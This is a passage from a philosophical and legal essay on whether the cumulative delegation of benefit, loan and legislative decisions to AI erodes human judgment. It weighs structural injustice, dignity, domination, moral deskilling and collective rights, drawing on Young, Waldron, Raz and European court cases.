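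Inequality can also develop over time, as when claimants in 2030 get their money sooner but claimants in 2060 inherit an office that nobody knows how to repair. This looks unfair, but Young's definition describes some people gaining at the same time as others are threatened, so it does not obviously cover a gain and a loss thirty years apart.

### How writers on AI have used the theory

Most philosophers who apply Young's theory to AI are concerned with unfair outcomes. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), argues that the usual mathematical measures of fairness derive from theories of just distribution and leave out structural injustice. Johannes Himmelreich and Désirée Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice* (2022), recommend the theory as a basis for governing AI and begin with a case of racial bias. They leave open how far AI is part of the structure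 of society. That question bears on the worry about delegation. If a benefits model belongs to the structure as courts and tax laws do, its spread changes the conditions under which everyone acts, even when its answers are fair.

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) examines the social arrangements that connect a high risk score with prison, and prison with a community's well-being. It models what happens when those connections become stronger or weaker, which goes beyond asking whether an algorithm treats Black defendants fairly. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) proposes measuring features of places, institutions and policies, and argues that corrections focused only on attributes such as race can introduce further injustice.

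Two papers from August 2026 go beyond distribution. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* takes up Young's point that respect is a relation between people, so it can't be divided up like money. *The Benchmark Trap* finds structural injustice in the way researchers evaluate AI systems, and argues that it also damages the epistemic fabric of AI research, roughly the field's ability to produce knowledge. A similar argument might apply to a benefits office that can no longer find out how its own rules work. But the paper is about benchmarks, and little of the wider literature discusses a society that stops making its own judgments. This may be partly because researchers can measure a gap in how a model treats two groups, but a loss that both groups share creates no such gap.

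### Responsibility without blame

Young's account of responsibility may be more useful for delegation than her definition. She contrasts it with what she calls the liability model, under which people look for an agent whose voluntary act caused a harm, in order to blame, punish or claim compensation. Young thinks this model is indispensable for wrongs such as a factory manager breaking labour law. But it treats harm as a departure from a normal background, and in structural injustice the harm comes from the background itself. A right to human review has much the same limitation, because it treats the delegation of nearly all other decisions as part of the normal background.

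Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they cannot trace any particular harm to their own actions. This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can fulfill it only by acting together. One shopper who boycotts clothes made in sweatshops will not change working conditions, and when one factory closes, others are likely to open elsewhere. Victims share the responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change and often know most about the problem, although they may need other people's support to act.

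Barry and Ferracioli reply that Young gives up on liability too quickly. She assumes that people are liable only if the harm would have been absent or smaller without their actions. But if Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join, both are liable. The same reasoning can apply to offices. Suppose a training course needs trainees from at least six of ten offices, and eight withdraw. The course would still have closed if any one of the eight had stayed. But any five withdrawals were enough to close it, and each of the eight belongs to a group of five that would not have been enough without it. On a test that some legal theorists use, all eight therefore contributed to the closure.

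An agent can contribute to an injustice without being at fault. Barry and Ferracioli would hold agents liable for some of the burden of reform if they help to sustain unjust rules, can find out what would improve matters, and can act without great sacrifice. If the loss of assessors is unjust, an office that knows it could keep assessors in practice with little sacrifice, and refuses, is a good candidate for liability, unlike an office that withdrew its trainees before anyone saw the danger.

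### Wiping the slate clean

In her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum objects that Young lets people off too easily. She argues that someone who has a responsibility to act this year and does nothing should be guilty next year of having failed. If responsibility is always forward-looking, that failure never counts against the person, who can put off the task indefinitely.

Barry and Ferracioli make a similar objection and add that the model can reward imprudence. Because Young asks more of agents with more power, a country that wasted its money would owe its workers less than one that managed it well. Delegation makes this problem acute, because a ministry that dismisses its assessors is less able to preserve human judgment than one that keeps them, and so seems to have less responsibility for preserving it.

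Young partly answers this. She keeps liability for specific wrongs, and Risse reports that she also allows people to criticise those who do too little. In other cases she avoids blame because it makes people defensive and divides those who need to cooperate. This is a reasonable tactic, though Barry and Ferracioli point out that blaming Nike for sweatshops helped to mobilise ordinary customers. Her tactical reasons also leave open what the ministry that dismissed its assessors now owes.

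The better reply is to amend the theory. In *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory*, Gentile (2024) reports Sangiovanni's conclusion that responsibility for structural injustice should look backward as well as forward. On this view, nobody has to blame the first manager who automated a type of claim. But if a ministry has promised to publish each year the share of claims that humans judge, and fails to do so, people can blame it, and its past neglect is a reason for it to pay more towards rebuilding the pool of reviewers.

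Maeve McKeown's three categories of structural injustice help identify when blame is appropriate. Browne and McKeown call a structural injustice pure if nobody intended or could foresee it and no agent can remedy it. It is avoidable if it is foreseeable and powerful agents could remedy it but don't, and deliberate if powerful agents actively perpetuate it because they benefit. McKeown counts homelessness as avoidable, so unlike Young she holds powerful agents morally responsible for situations like Sandy's.

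In McKeown's scheme, any injustice in delegation can move from one category to another. When offices first automated simple claims, nobody may have foreseen the combined effect. Now that researchers have described it, the continuing loss is avoidable if a benefits ministry could require officials to decide a random sample of claims but chooses not to. The loss would become deliberate if a software company lobbied against such samples to keep its customers dependent.

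Bufacchi objects that McKeown takes for granted what makes something an injustice and does not analyse intention enough. Applied to delegation, McKeown's categories can show who could have prevented a shared loss of judgment, but not that the loss was unjust. It is also unclear whether a company acts deliberately if it knows that its customers will lose their expertise but wants only the sales.

### Dividing the work among four agents

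Young gives four guides to how much people should do. They should do more if they have more power over the process, if they are privileged by it and can change without serious hardship, if they have a strong interest in changing it, or if they can organise with others. She offers no formula for weighing these and leaves people considerable discretion over what they do.

The plan for a benefits office's 90 reviewers to spend one day in five deciding ordinary claims unaided would cost 18 salaries a year. If justice entitles people at risk of wrongful refusals to this safeguard, the company that developed the model, the ministry, an association of benefits assessors and a citizen who receives a small housing benefit could share the work as follows.

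| Agent | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability | A reasonable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Controls the software's design | High, from sales | Weak | Moderate, through industry groups | Let reviewers record an answer before seeing the model's; contribute to the cost |
| Ministry | Controls staffing and budget | High, from saved salaries | Mixed | High, across all its offices | Fund the 18 posts; publish the human-judged share |
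| Professional body | Can set standards but cannot fund posts | Low | Strong | High, among assessors | Define unaided competence; test for it; press the ministry |
| Citizen | Very little | Small, from faster payment | Real but easily overlooked | Low alone, higher in a group | Join a claimants' group; raise the issue with candidates |

The ministry should do the most, since only it can create the posts, but it also saves money by leaving things as they are. Young observes that powerful agents often have the greatest interest in keeping an unjust arrangement, and concludes that less powerful people must put pressure on them. If the ministry refuses to create the posts, the professional body should therefore do more than set standards. It could publish evidence of what its members can no longer do and take it to parliament with claimants' groups. Its members would gain from extra posts, so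 someone independent should check its estimate of how many assessors the country needs.

The developer's profits are a reason to ask it for money, for example through a lower contract price, but not a reason to let it decide what counts as competent review. The citizen's share of the responsibility is small, and even smaller if she is struggling to pay her rent. She would not meet it by asking for a human review of her own claim, because that would leave the ministry's staffing plan unchanged.

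## Whether dignity names the loss

Structural injustice poorly describes a loss that everyone shares, because it implies that some people gain at others' expense. Human dignity does not imply this, since everyone has it equally. Lawmakers already cite dignity to support the right to human review. They object, Shany reports, that an algorithm decides about a person's "data shadow" instead of the person. If delegation can offend the dignity of humanity as a whole, dignity might also explain what is wrong with cumulative delegation.

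### The person as a mere object

Kant held that people must never treat humanity, in themselves or in anyone else, merely as a means. In the mid-twentieth century the German jurist Günter Dürig developed this principle into a legal test, as Bratiloveanu explains in *Objektformel* (2014). Under his "object formula", the state violates human dignity if it treats a person as a mere object. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes dignity inviolable, and the Federal Constitutional Court uses the formula to interpret this guarantee.

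The formula is narrower than it sounds. In the early 1960s the authorities fined a Bavarian woman 100 marks for refusing to answer the 60 questions of a compulsory household survey. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* states that cataloguing a person's entire personality would violate their dignity, even if the data were anonymous. But the Court upheld the questions in dispute, which asked about holiday travel. It accepted that a modern state must collect facts about people in bulk, provided that what it called administrative "depersonalisation" stayed within limits.

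In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The Court reasoned that the passengers could not influence what happened to them, and that the state would be killing them as a means of saving others. Dignity did not protect the hijackers in the same way, because they could avert the attack by giving up their plan. So whether the state treats someone as an object depends on how it acts towards that person, and the Court requires judges to assess this in each case.

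If a benefits office's software refused a claimant and nobody let her explain that her August earnings were seasonal, the office would come close to treating her as an object. If a caseworker listens and corrects the decision, that complaint no longer applies. The formula therefore supports a right to human review, but gives no reason to oppose the millions of decisions that nobody contests.

### A rank that entitles people to an answer

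Waldron's *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009) describes dignity as a high rank that everyone now holds. Dukes and bishops once had dignities that entitled them to deference. Waldron argues that modern law has extended much of this treatment to everyone instead of abolishing rank. In 1606, for example, a court held that officers had acted unlawfully in arresting the Countess of Rutland over a £1,000 debt. Creditors could have commoners arrested for debt at the time, but now nobody goes to prison for it.

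Another such entitlement is a hearing. Waldron argues that applying a rule to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has her own view of how the rule applies to her. A tribunal must listen to that view and respond to it in its reasons. This explains better than the object formula does why a claimant may want a response to her view as well as a correct result.

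It may also explain why a human should give the answer. Nobles had a right to trial by their peers, which the court mentioned in the countess's case. If everyone now holds that privilege, a claimant could argue that only another human is her peer. This goes beyond Waldron's argument, but it would give the right to human review a basis that does not depend on humans being more accurate than machines. A claimant who preferred a quick answer from a machine could still waive the privilege.

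### When institutions treat everyone with respect

Suppose the offices in the imagined country meet all these demands. Their software gives every claimant reasons she can understand and invites her to reply, and a competent human reviews her case if she asks. Hardly anyone asks, so humans judge 2% of cases. The state has treated nobody as an object and has answered everyone who wanted an answer.

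On Waldron's account, something may still be missing, because a high rank involves more than hearings. When a law requires people to drive at a reasonable speed in fog, they have to work out what is reasonable, and Waldron says this gives ordinary people "the dignity of judges". He regards the vote as an entitlement to a say in affairs of state that noblemen once held and millions now share. He quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who said that under the rule of wise guardians he would miss having some part in public affairs, although he knew his own vote decided nothing.

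If software told every driver the reasonable speed and every official the reasonable decision, people would judge much less for themselves, but they might not lose their rank. A duke who lets a steward run his estate is still a duke, because a rank consists of entitlements, and he can keep those without using them. He has a problem only if he can no longer take back control of the estate. Likewise, whether a society could take back its decisions depends on its pool of reviewers and its institutions, which nobody can assess by examining how an office treated one claimant.

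Waldron also distinguishes rank from value. People respect someone who holds a rank, whereas they protect or promote a thing that has value. A tradition of human judging can have value but cannot hold a rank, so anyone who claims that its disappearance violates dignity has to identify something else that holds the rank. The obvious candidate is humanity.

### Humanity in one's own person

Kant's principle covers how people treat themselves, so it might condemn delegation even where everyone consents. In a passage on servility that Waldron quotes, Kant tells his readers to be nobody's lackey and accept no favours they could do without. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) he mocks people who let a book understand for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. He allows a person to put off thinking for herself for a while, but says that renouncing enlightenment for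 good, for herself and even more for her descendants, would violate the sacred right of humanity.

A citizen who let machines make all her moral judgments would fit this description. But Kant uses "humanity" to mean a person's capacity to set ends and act on reasons, not the human species. A borrower who accepts an instant loan decision still uses that capacity when she plans her life and argues with her family about right and wrong. A country could therefore delegate every loan and benefit decision without making any citizen servile. Kant also treats servility as a failure of virtue, which the state may not correct by force.

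His remark about descendants is more useful. In it, he condemns arrangements that would stop later generations from thinking for themselves, even if everyone alive accepted them. This is a good objection to delegation that nobody could reverse, but a much weaker one to a country that uses machines widely while keeping enough trained people to change course.

### Habermas on the species

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas considers what might protect humanity as a species in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). Its main essay, *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, is about parents who might one day select or modify their children's genes. Habermas fears that someone with a programmed genome might no longer see herself as the author of her own life, or as the equal of the people who programmed her.

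In the German debate about embryos, one side held that embryos have full human dignity and the other that dignity begins at birth. Habermas replies that something can be "not for us to dispose over" without having the inviolability of a person with rights. He bases this weaker protection on an "ethics of the species", meaning an understanding of what humans are that morality itself depends on. In Mary Varney Rorty's summary, people presuppose that they direct their own lives, that others are their equals by birth, and that they want to live morally together.

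One could add that people understand themselves as beings who judge one another and answer for their judgments. If machines took over all judging, that understanding might fade without anyone having been wronged. A legislature could therefore object to cumulative delegation without claiming that the human species has rights. This argument would also suit a loss that comes in degrees, since Habermas claims only that the ethics of the species gives people reason to proceed with "caution and moderation".

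However, the comparison with genes is imperfect. A genetically programmed child is a particular person who cannot undo what her parents chose. But nobody has programmed a citizen whose benefits office uses software, and that citizen can still learn to judge.

Habermas also faces an objection about neutrality. He generally wants philosophy to let people decide for themselves what makes a life good. *Ruptured formalism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, criticises him for giving up this restraint when the self-understanding of the whole species is at stake. The objection is even stronger for delegation. Some citizens value taking part in judging, while others would rather not do jury service again, and a law based on what humans essentially are would favour the first group. Habermas himself cites past debates over whether vaccination, heart surgery and organ transplants went too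 far, none of which stopped the technology. People who now welcome all three may expect to welcome machine judgment too.

### Manuel Wackenheim's job

Courts have sometimes used dignity to override the wishes of the person it is supposed to protect. Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began working in discotheques in 1991. He wore protective gear, and customers threw him a short distance onto an air bed. That October the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of these events. Wackenheim challenged the ban, and the administrative court in Versailles annulled it because nothing suggested the event would disturb public order.

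In 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reversed that ruling. It held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so a mayor could ban the event whatever the local circumstances. The company stopped organising such events, and Wackenheim lost his work. In a complaint to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, he argued that there were no jobs for people like him in France and that dignity consists in having a job. His lawyer asked whether mayors would now become censors of public morality.

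He lost again in the Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), but the decision is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Committee considered only whether the ban discriminated against him, and did not hold that dignity always overrides consent. It found that the ban had an objective basis, because only people with dwarfism could be thrown, and that France had shown the ban was necessary to protect public order, which involves considerations of dignity.

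The French approach appeals to someone worried about cumulative delegation because it prevents waiver. A legislature could forbid Marta to trade her right to human review for a cheaper loan, just as the mayor forbade Wackenheim to sell his participation. The danger is paternalism, or overriding an adult's choice for her own good. *“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* argues that the case reveals a deep tension between human rights based on dignity and human rights based on agency, and stresses that Wackenheim, not the club owner, challenged the ban.

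Paternalism is harder to defend in delegation than it was in France. Many people would find it degrading to be thrown for entertainment, but getting a correct benefit payment in a day is not degrading. If the state made a claimant wait six months for a human decision, she could reply, much as Wackenheim did, that dignity means being able to pay the rent. She might even be able to invoke a human right. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, notes that people could demand AI services under the rights to health and to the benefits of scientific progress.

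A ban need not be paternalistic if it protects other people. The French government argued that Wackenheim's interests should not prevail to the detriment of the community he belonged to, and publicly mocking one person with dwarfism may well encourage contempt for others. To restrict a borrower for a similar reason, a legislature would have to show that her choice harms other people. That harm would then justify the restriction, and appealing to dignity would add little.

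Stretching the concept could also damage it. *Große Würde, kleine Münze* (roughly "great dignity, small change"), a 2001 article in the newspaper FAZ, describes how German courts and writers had come to invoke the dignity clause in everyday matters. German courts do not balance dignity against other interests, which is why the lives of people on the ground could not outweigh the passengers' dignity. If every delegated decision violated dignity, an office could not justify the violation by pointing to shorter queues. Courts would have to either forbid nearly all delegation or start balancing dignity against other interests, and such balancing would weaken its protection against torture and humiliation.

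### Other names for the loss

Four other ideas might describe the loss better than dignity does, one of which is collective self-rule. A people governs itself only if its members can understand and change what officials do in their name. They can't do this if nobody can judge the quality of the work they delegate or replace it.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A firm that could secretly change the terms of a country's benefits model would likewise dominate claimants, even if it never did. But domination requires someone who holds the power. If the public firmly controlled the model, Pettit would have less to object to, even if hardly any humans judged claims.

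Shannon Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) is about character. She argues that people develop moral skills through practice, as artisans develop theirs, and that machines can take that practice away. Someone who cares for a sick parent may learn patience and how to respond to need, but might learn neither if a robot did the work. Vallor also thinks that well-designed technology could improve moral skills. Her argument applies to caseworkers who decide whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing an appointment, but hardly to those who check income thresholds. The evidence for moral deskilling is thin, since the best studies of lost skill concern tasks such as finding growths in the bowel.

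Answerability is the duty to give one's reasons to people entitled to ask for them. When a claimant asks an official why she refused his claim, she must defend the refusal or reconsider it. A model can produce reasons too, but unless a person adopts them, nobody is committed to them or has to act differently if they turn out to be bad.

| Description | Loss | Who bears it | Remedy implied |
|---|---|---|---|
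| Dignity | Respectful treatment, or standing as someone who must be heard | Each person whom an institution treats as an object | A hearing and human review |
| Collective self-rule | The people's ability to understand and change what officials do in their name | Citizens jointly | Public decisions about how far to delegate; independent expertise; a workable way back |
| Freedom from domination (Pettit) | Protection from power that others can use at will | Everyone subject to whoever controls the system | Public control of the system; effective ways to contest its use |
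| Moral skill (Vallor) | Practised ability to judge other people's claims | Those who would have judged, and people who depend on them | Regular practice; tools that leave the judging to people |
| Answerability | Someone who must defend the decision or change it | The person affected, and the public | A named official who adopts the reasons and can act on objections |

### A free vote on laws that software drafted

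In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it, which the other councillors had not known. Suppose a national parliament openly does the same with a housing benefit law. It sets the law's aims, has a model draft all 300 pages, debates a summary, and passes the law in a free vote by 180 to 120. The law is clear and fair, and anyone can contest its application before a human judge. Over the next few years, parliament adopts all its laws this way.

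None of this treats anyone as an object. Dignity might even count in favour of the drafts. Waldron cites the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought that governing people by laws that are public, clear and possible to obey respects them as responsible agents. Software may write clearer laws than a tired committee.

Whether citizens are dominated depends on who controls the model. The risk is small if parliament can inspect the model, replace it and reject its drafts. If parliament relies on one company that could tilt the drafts without anyone noticing, Pettit's objection applies even if the company is honest. Vallor's objection, which concerns the loss of skill, takes longer to apply. Members of parliament already leave details to professional drafters, so the skill most at risk is the drafters' ability to weigh a tenant's interests against a landlord's in a particular clause.

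Suppose a constituent asks her representative why section 41 excludes people who sublet a room. He voted for the law but can only repeat the model's summary. Representatives may know no more about long bills drafted by humans, but an official in the ministry chose what those bills exclude, and a committee can summon the official to explain the choice. If nobody chose the exclusion, somebody would have to examine the clause and take responsibility for keeping it.

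Self-rule seems to best describe what is at stake. The free vote and parliament's power to repeal the law both matter, but a vote gives the people less control if no member can tell a good draft from a bad one, or if parliament has nobody left who can write an alternative. An answerable official is one safeguard, because she has to understand a clause to defend it.

### Whether respect depends on a society that judges

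Defenders of dignity can reply that this comparison takes respectful treatment for granted. A hearing respects a claimant only if the reviewer can understand her point of view and might be persuaded by it. If reviewers lost that ability through lack of practice, hearings would become a formality. Respect for each person may therefore depend on a society in which humans still make judgments themselves.

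Waldron offers a model for this reply in Hannah Arendt's account of ancient Athens. Athenian citizens did not think they were naturally equal, but made one another political equals through practices such as equal votes, an equal right to speak and equal liability for jury service. If people also partly construct human dignity, it may not survive the loss of the practices that sustain it.

German law can accommodate this argument. The Federal Constitutional Court holds that fundamental rights have an "objective dimension", so the state must protect what they guarantee as well as refrain from violating them. *Basic Law at 60* likewise reads the dignity clause as promising legal institutions that embody a "republican culture of respect". A court might therefore find that a government had failed to protect dignity by letting its pool of reviewers disappear, even if no one had yet received a bad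 hearing.

This is the best case for dignity. It starts from the claims of particular people and protects the conditions for respecting those claims, without giving rights to the species or overriding a borrower's choice. But it requires only enough human judgment to keep hearings genuine, and the 90 reviewers who spend one day in five on ordinary claims might provide that. It would also be hard to enforce, because the Court gives the state wide discretion over how to protect rights, and Shany considers enforcement based on individual victims largely ineffective against AI's dispersed effects.

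To show that humans should judge most cases, defenders would need to argue that people cannot see one another as equals in rank unless they regularly make decisions about one another. Jury service makes this plausible, since a juror has to take a stranger's fate seriously and knows that a stranger might one day decide hers. But a country could keep its juries and elections, have officials decide a sample of benefit claims, and leave the rest to machines.

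## Collective rights to keep human judgment

A country that keeps its juries and has officials decide a sample of benefit claims protects human judgment as something its citizens share. Perhaps citizens could insist on this together, though none could do so for her own sake. Individual rights such as Article 22 of the GDPR miss harms that spread across society, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on regulation and the errors of generative AI, also argues.

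People use the word "collective" for different legal claims. Thousands of borrowers can bring their individual claims in one lawsuit, and a trade union can have rights of its own. People can also hold a right jointly because they share an interest in something, even if none of them has enough at stake to hold it alone. Joseph Raz called this a collective right.

### Many borrowers, one lawsuit

Suppose the model that treated Marta's parental leave as unemployment also refused 6,000 other parents. If 2% of them complained, the bank would correct 120 decisions. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on her behalf, and member states may let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a case that Germany's federation of consumer organisations had brought against Meta. It held that an organisation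 acting without authorisation need not identify a particular victim or prove that anyone suffered actual harm.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved organisations seek compensation or an injunction when a trader breaches certain EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. They do not need any consumer's consent to seek an injunction.

These laws can largely overcome low take-up, since one lawsuit could help all 6,000 parents, including those who never suspected an error. But even if a lawsuit made the bank correct its model, the model would still decide as many loans as before. To challenge the delegation itself, the organisation would have to show that the bank had broken a rule. A bank with valid consent and an accurate model may have broken none, and borrowers whom the model treated lawfully have no grievances to combine in a lawsuit. The Directive also covers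 only traders' dealings with consumers, so it would rarely apply to a benefits office and never to a judge.

*Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* (2025) proposes a stronger remedy for groups harmed by AI that generates pictures of cities. Groups would file structured reports of faults, institutions would set thresholds at which they must act, and citizen panels would review the changes. A benefits authority could set a similar threshold and reopen its training course whenever fewer than 500 people could decide claims unaided. It would have to count them itself, because no claimant's report would reveal the shortage.

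### Rights that belong to an organisation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes Peter French's contrast between people who happen to be at a bus stop and an organisation with offices and decision procedures. The organisation remains the same organisation when its members change, and it can act, so it is a more plausible holder of rights.

In Germany, for example, an employer who wants to introduce technology that can monitor staff needs the approval of the elected works council, or of an arbitration panel if the two cannot agree. An employee who doesn't mind the monitoring cannot waive this requirement, because the right belongs to the council.

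A legislature could give a professional body of benefits assessors a similar say over closing a training course. Someone would then have both the knowledge and the standing to object. But the body would act for its members, who might accept the closure in return for better pensions. Citizens who depend on the assessors would have no say in that bargain.

The political philosopher Peter Jones distinguishes two conceptions of a group right. On the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single entity, while on the collective conception, its members hold it jointly. A corporate right to human judgment would require a nation, or humanity, to have moral standing apart from its members, and many philosophers deny that groups have such standing. A collective right requires only that the members themselves have moral standing and share an interest.

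### Raz's three conditions

Raz's first condition is that some interest of human beings must justify imposing a duty on someone. The best candidate is the interest in security discussed earlier, a citizen's assurance that somebody could take over from the machines.

Whether the interest in security justifies a duty depends on what the duty requires. The earlier plan to keep 90 reviewers in practice cost 18 salaries a year, which at €50,000 each is €900,000, or about two cents for each of 40 million citizens. The interest in security easily justifies that. Having caseworkers decide another 4 million claims a year would require 2,000 caseworkers and cost €100 million. At the error rates used earlier, 8% for caseworkers and 5% for the model, it could also add up to 120,000 wrongful refusals. The people refused would have a strong interest against such a duty, so Raz's first condition supports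 keeping a competent reserve much more clearly than it supports having humans judge most cases.

The second condition is that people must share the interest as members of a group, and both the interest and the right must be in a good that is public to them. A good is public if nobody in the group can be excluded from it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. The assurance that people could take over meets this condition, but a reviewer's time does not, because an hour spent on Marta's file is unavailable to everyone else. A right to human review therefore cannot become a collective right merely because every citizen has it.

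The third condition is that no single member's interest is enough to justify the duty. This seems to hold for the reserve, since a citizen may have a substantial reason to want security, but the state would hardly have to keep 90 people practised for her alone. The duty to give Marta a competent reviewer remains an individual matter because it rests on her own interest.

The argument then depends on giving moral weight to the number of people affected. Raz allows a group's size to affect both whether it has a right and how much weight that right has, whereas Scanlon's contractualism does not add up many people's small objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a linguistic minority favours Raz, at least for public spending. When a minority asks the state to provide services in its language, it seems implausible to ignore whether it has 50 speakers or 5 million. Anyone who accepts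 this can count the interests of 40 million people in favour of a modest public expense without also letting them outweigh one person's agony.

Raz's test could also support a collective right to delegation if machines are better at providing honest, inexpensive administration. Citizens share an interest in such administration, and it too is a public good. *Group rights and shared interests* points out that accounts like Raz's can treat stamp collectors and nations alike, as individuals united by a shared interest. The two rights would be compatible if the right to keep human judgment required only a small reserve of it.

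### Whether judging together is a good in itself

Denise Réaume thinks that group rights concern a special kind of public good, which she calls participatory. People must produce and enjoy such a good together, as they do a team game or a convivial party. Security and clean air are not participatory, because each person can enjoy them without taking part in anything. Réaume argues that only a group can hold a right to a participatory good.

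Jeremy Waldron calls such goods communal. In *Can communal goods be human rights?* (2009, first published in 1987), he considers claims to peace, economic development and a sound environment that people had begun to call a new generation of human rights. He holds that groups may have rights to communal goods, but that human rights belong to individuals. A collective right to human judgment could therefore be a genuine right without being a human right.

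Marmor (2001) describes communal goods as those that take a community to produce, sustain or enjoy. A good may meet only some of these requirements. A country needs teachers, colleagues and a shared body of past cases to sustain competent benefits assessors, but a claimant can enjoy a correct payment by herself. Jurors, by contrast, listen to one another, decide together about a fellow citizen and know that someone else may one day decide about them. If software gave each juror the right verdict in advance, the defendant might lose nothing, but the jurors would no longer be deciding together.

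| Good | Can one person enjoy it alone? | Human judging it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt, correct decision | Yes | None, if machines decide well |
| Assurance that people could take over | Yes, although everyone else has it too | A reserve of people in regular practice |
| Deciding together about one another | No | Wide participation, as on juries |

Most of the work that offices now delegate produces the goods in the first two rows. When a caseworker checks a claimant's August earnings, the two are not taking part in a shared practice, and the claimant would probably prefer to have no contact with her. Human judgment in benefits and lending is therefore mainly a means to good decisions and security. It is closer to a participatory good in juries, legislatures and perhaps the setting of benefit rules, where citizens decide how to treat one another.

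Even there, Réaume's account limits what the right can demand, because the rights she has in mind bind outsiders. A linguistic minority can ask the majority to respect and support its language, but cannot force its own reluctant members to speak it. If a whole society stops judging, there is no outside majority to bind. Its citizens could still hold the right against the state and large firms, which might have to keep courses open and leave room for juries. But if citizens lost interest in judging one another, the practice could end without anyone violating the right.

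James Morauta objects that, as a matter of logic, an individual could have a right that others join her in a participatory good. The objection seems correct, but it does not help a lone defender of human judgment. Such a right would give her power over how everyone else lives, and an equal citizen has no claim to such power.

### An association of older women

Courts have begun to deal with losses that affect nearly everyone, mainly in climate cases. Their first difficulty is deciding who may sue. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women and several individual women complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older people. The Swiss courts had refused to hear the case on its merits.

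The European Convention on Human Rights does not allow people to sue purely in the public interest. An applicant must normally be a victim, meaning that the failure she complains about affects her directly. Because climate change affects everyone to some degree, the European Court of Human Rights was concerned that a generous definition of a victim would let almost anyone sue over general climate policy, while a strict one might leave even obvious government failures without a remedy.

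The Court set a strict test for individuals, who had to show that climate change exposed them to effects of high intensity and that they had a pressing need for individual protection. Four women failed this test. The Court accepted that heatwaves had affected their quality of life, but not that they had a critical medical condition that the adaptation measures available in Switzerland could not relieve.

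The association faced a different test. It had to be lawfully established, dedicated to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and genuinely qualified to represent them. It did not have to show that any member would qualify as a victim. The Court reasoned that climate litigation is complex and expensive, that its outcome affects many people, and that those who will suffer most have little voice in current decisions. It then found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly by failing to quantify its emission limits through a carbon budget or otherwise.

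Sefkow-Werner's *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* (2025) contrasts the high threshold for individuals with the mostly formal criteria for the association. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* considers the association's standing an important step, but argues that the judgment effectively excludes individual victims.

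The association represented its members' individual rights. It claimed no corporate right, because an association has no health that could be harmed. But because none of the members had to qualify as a victim, the procedure worked somewhat like a collective right. An association of benefit claimants could meet similar formal conditions and ask a government to count the decisions that humans still make, much as Switzerland should have quantified its emission limits.

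A claimants' association would struggle to identify the right at stake. The European Court of Human Rights adopted the rule on associations specifically for climate change, and said it could not consider an abstract complaint about declining living conditions without regard to the effect on particular people or groups. The Swiss women in that case had evidence that heatwaves increase deaths among people like them. The association could now offer only a few studies of lost skill and some projections.

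### Using up later people's freedom

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2021) took almost the opposite view of standing in *Neubauer*. It let individuals sue, many of them young, but denied standing to two environmental associations that called themselves "advocates of nature". The court did not count the number of people affected against the individuals, because a law can affect a person's own rights even if it affects everyone else's too.

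The complainants challenged a 2019 statute that required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but contained little detail on cuts after that. The Court found a violation of the complainants' future freedom, but did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change.

The reasoning starts from the Basic Law, which requires the state to protect the climate. To stop warming at a given temperature, a country can emit only a limited further amount of carbon dioxide, and it can remove hardly any of what it emits. Every tonne that the statute permitted before 2030 therefore left less for later. Since almost everything people do causes emissions, a country that had used up most of that amount by 2030 would have to restrict nearly every kind of freedom, quickly and severely. The current statute already set up those restrictions,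 so the complainants could challenge it before they felt them. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), its summary of the order, describes fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom". The legislature had until the end of 2022 to plan the later reductions in more detail.

A country that lets its pool of human reviewers shrink also limits the choices people have later. Voters in 2050 who want a different benefits policy, for example, might find nobody able to design it.

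The comparison is weaker in two ways. A pool of reviewers can recover, although slowly, as long as some experienced people remain to teach. More importantly, German constitutional law already required the country to stop adding to global warming, which made the later restrictions inevitable. The constitution does not similarly require that decisions be returned from machines to people, so a court could not say that today's delegation commits anyone to a future loss of legal freedom.

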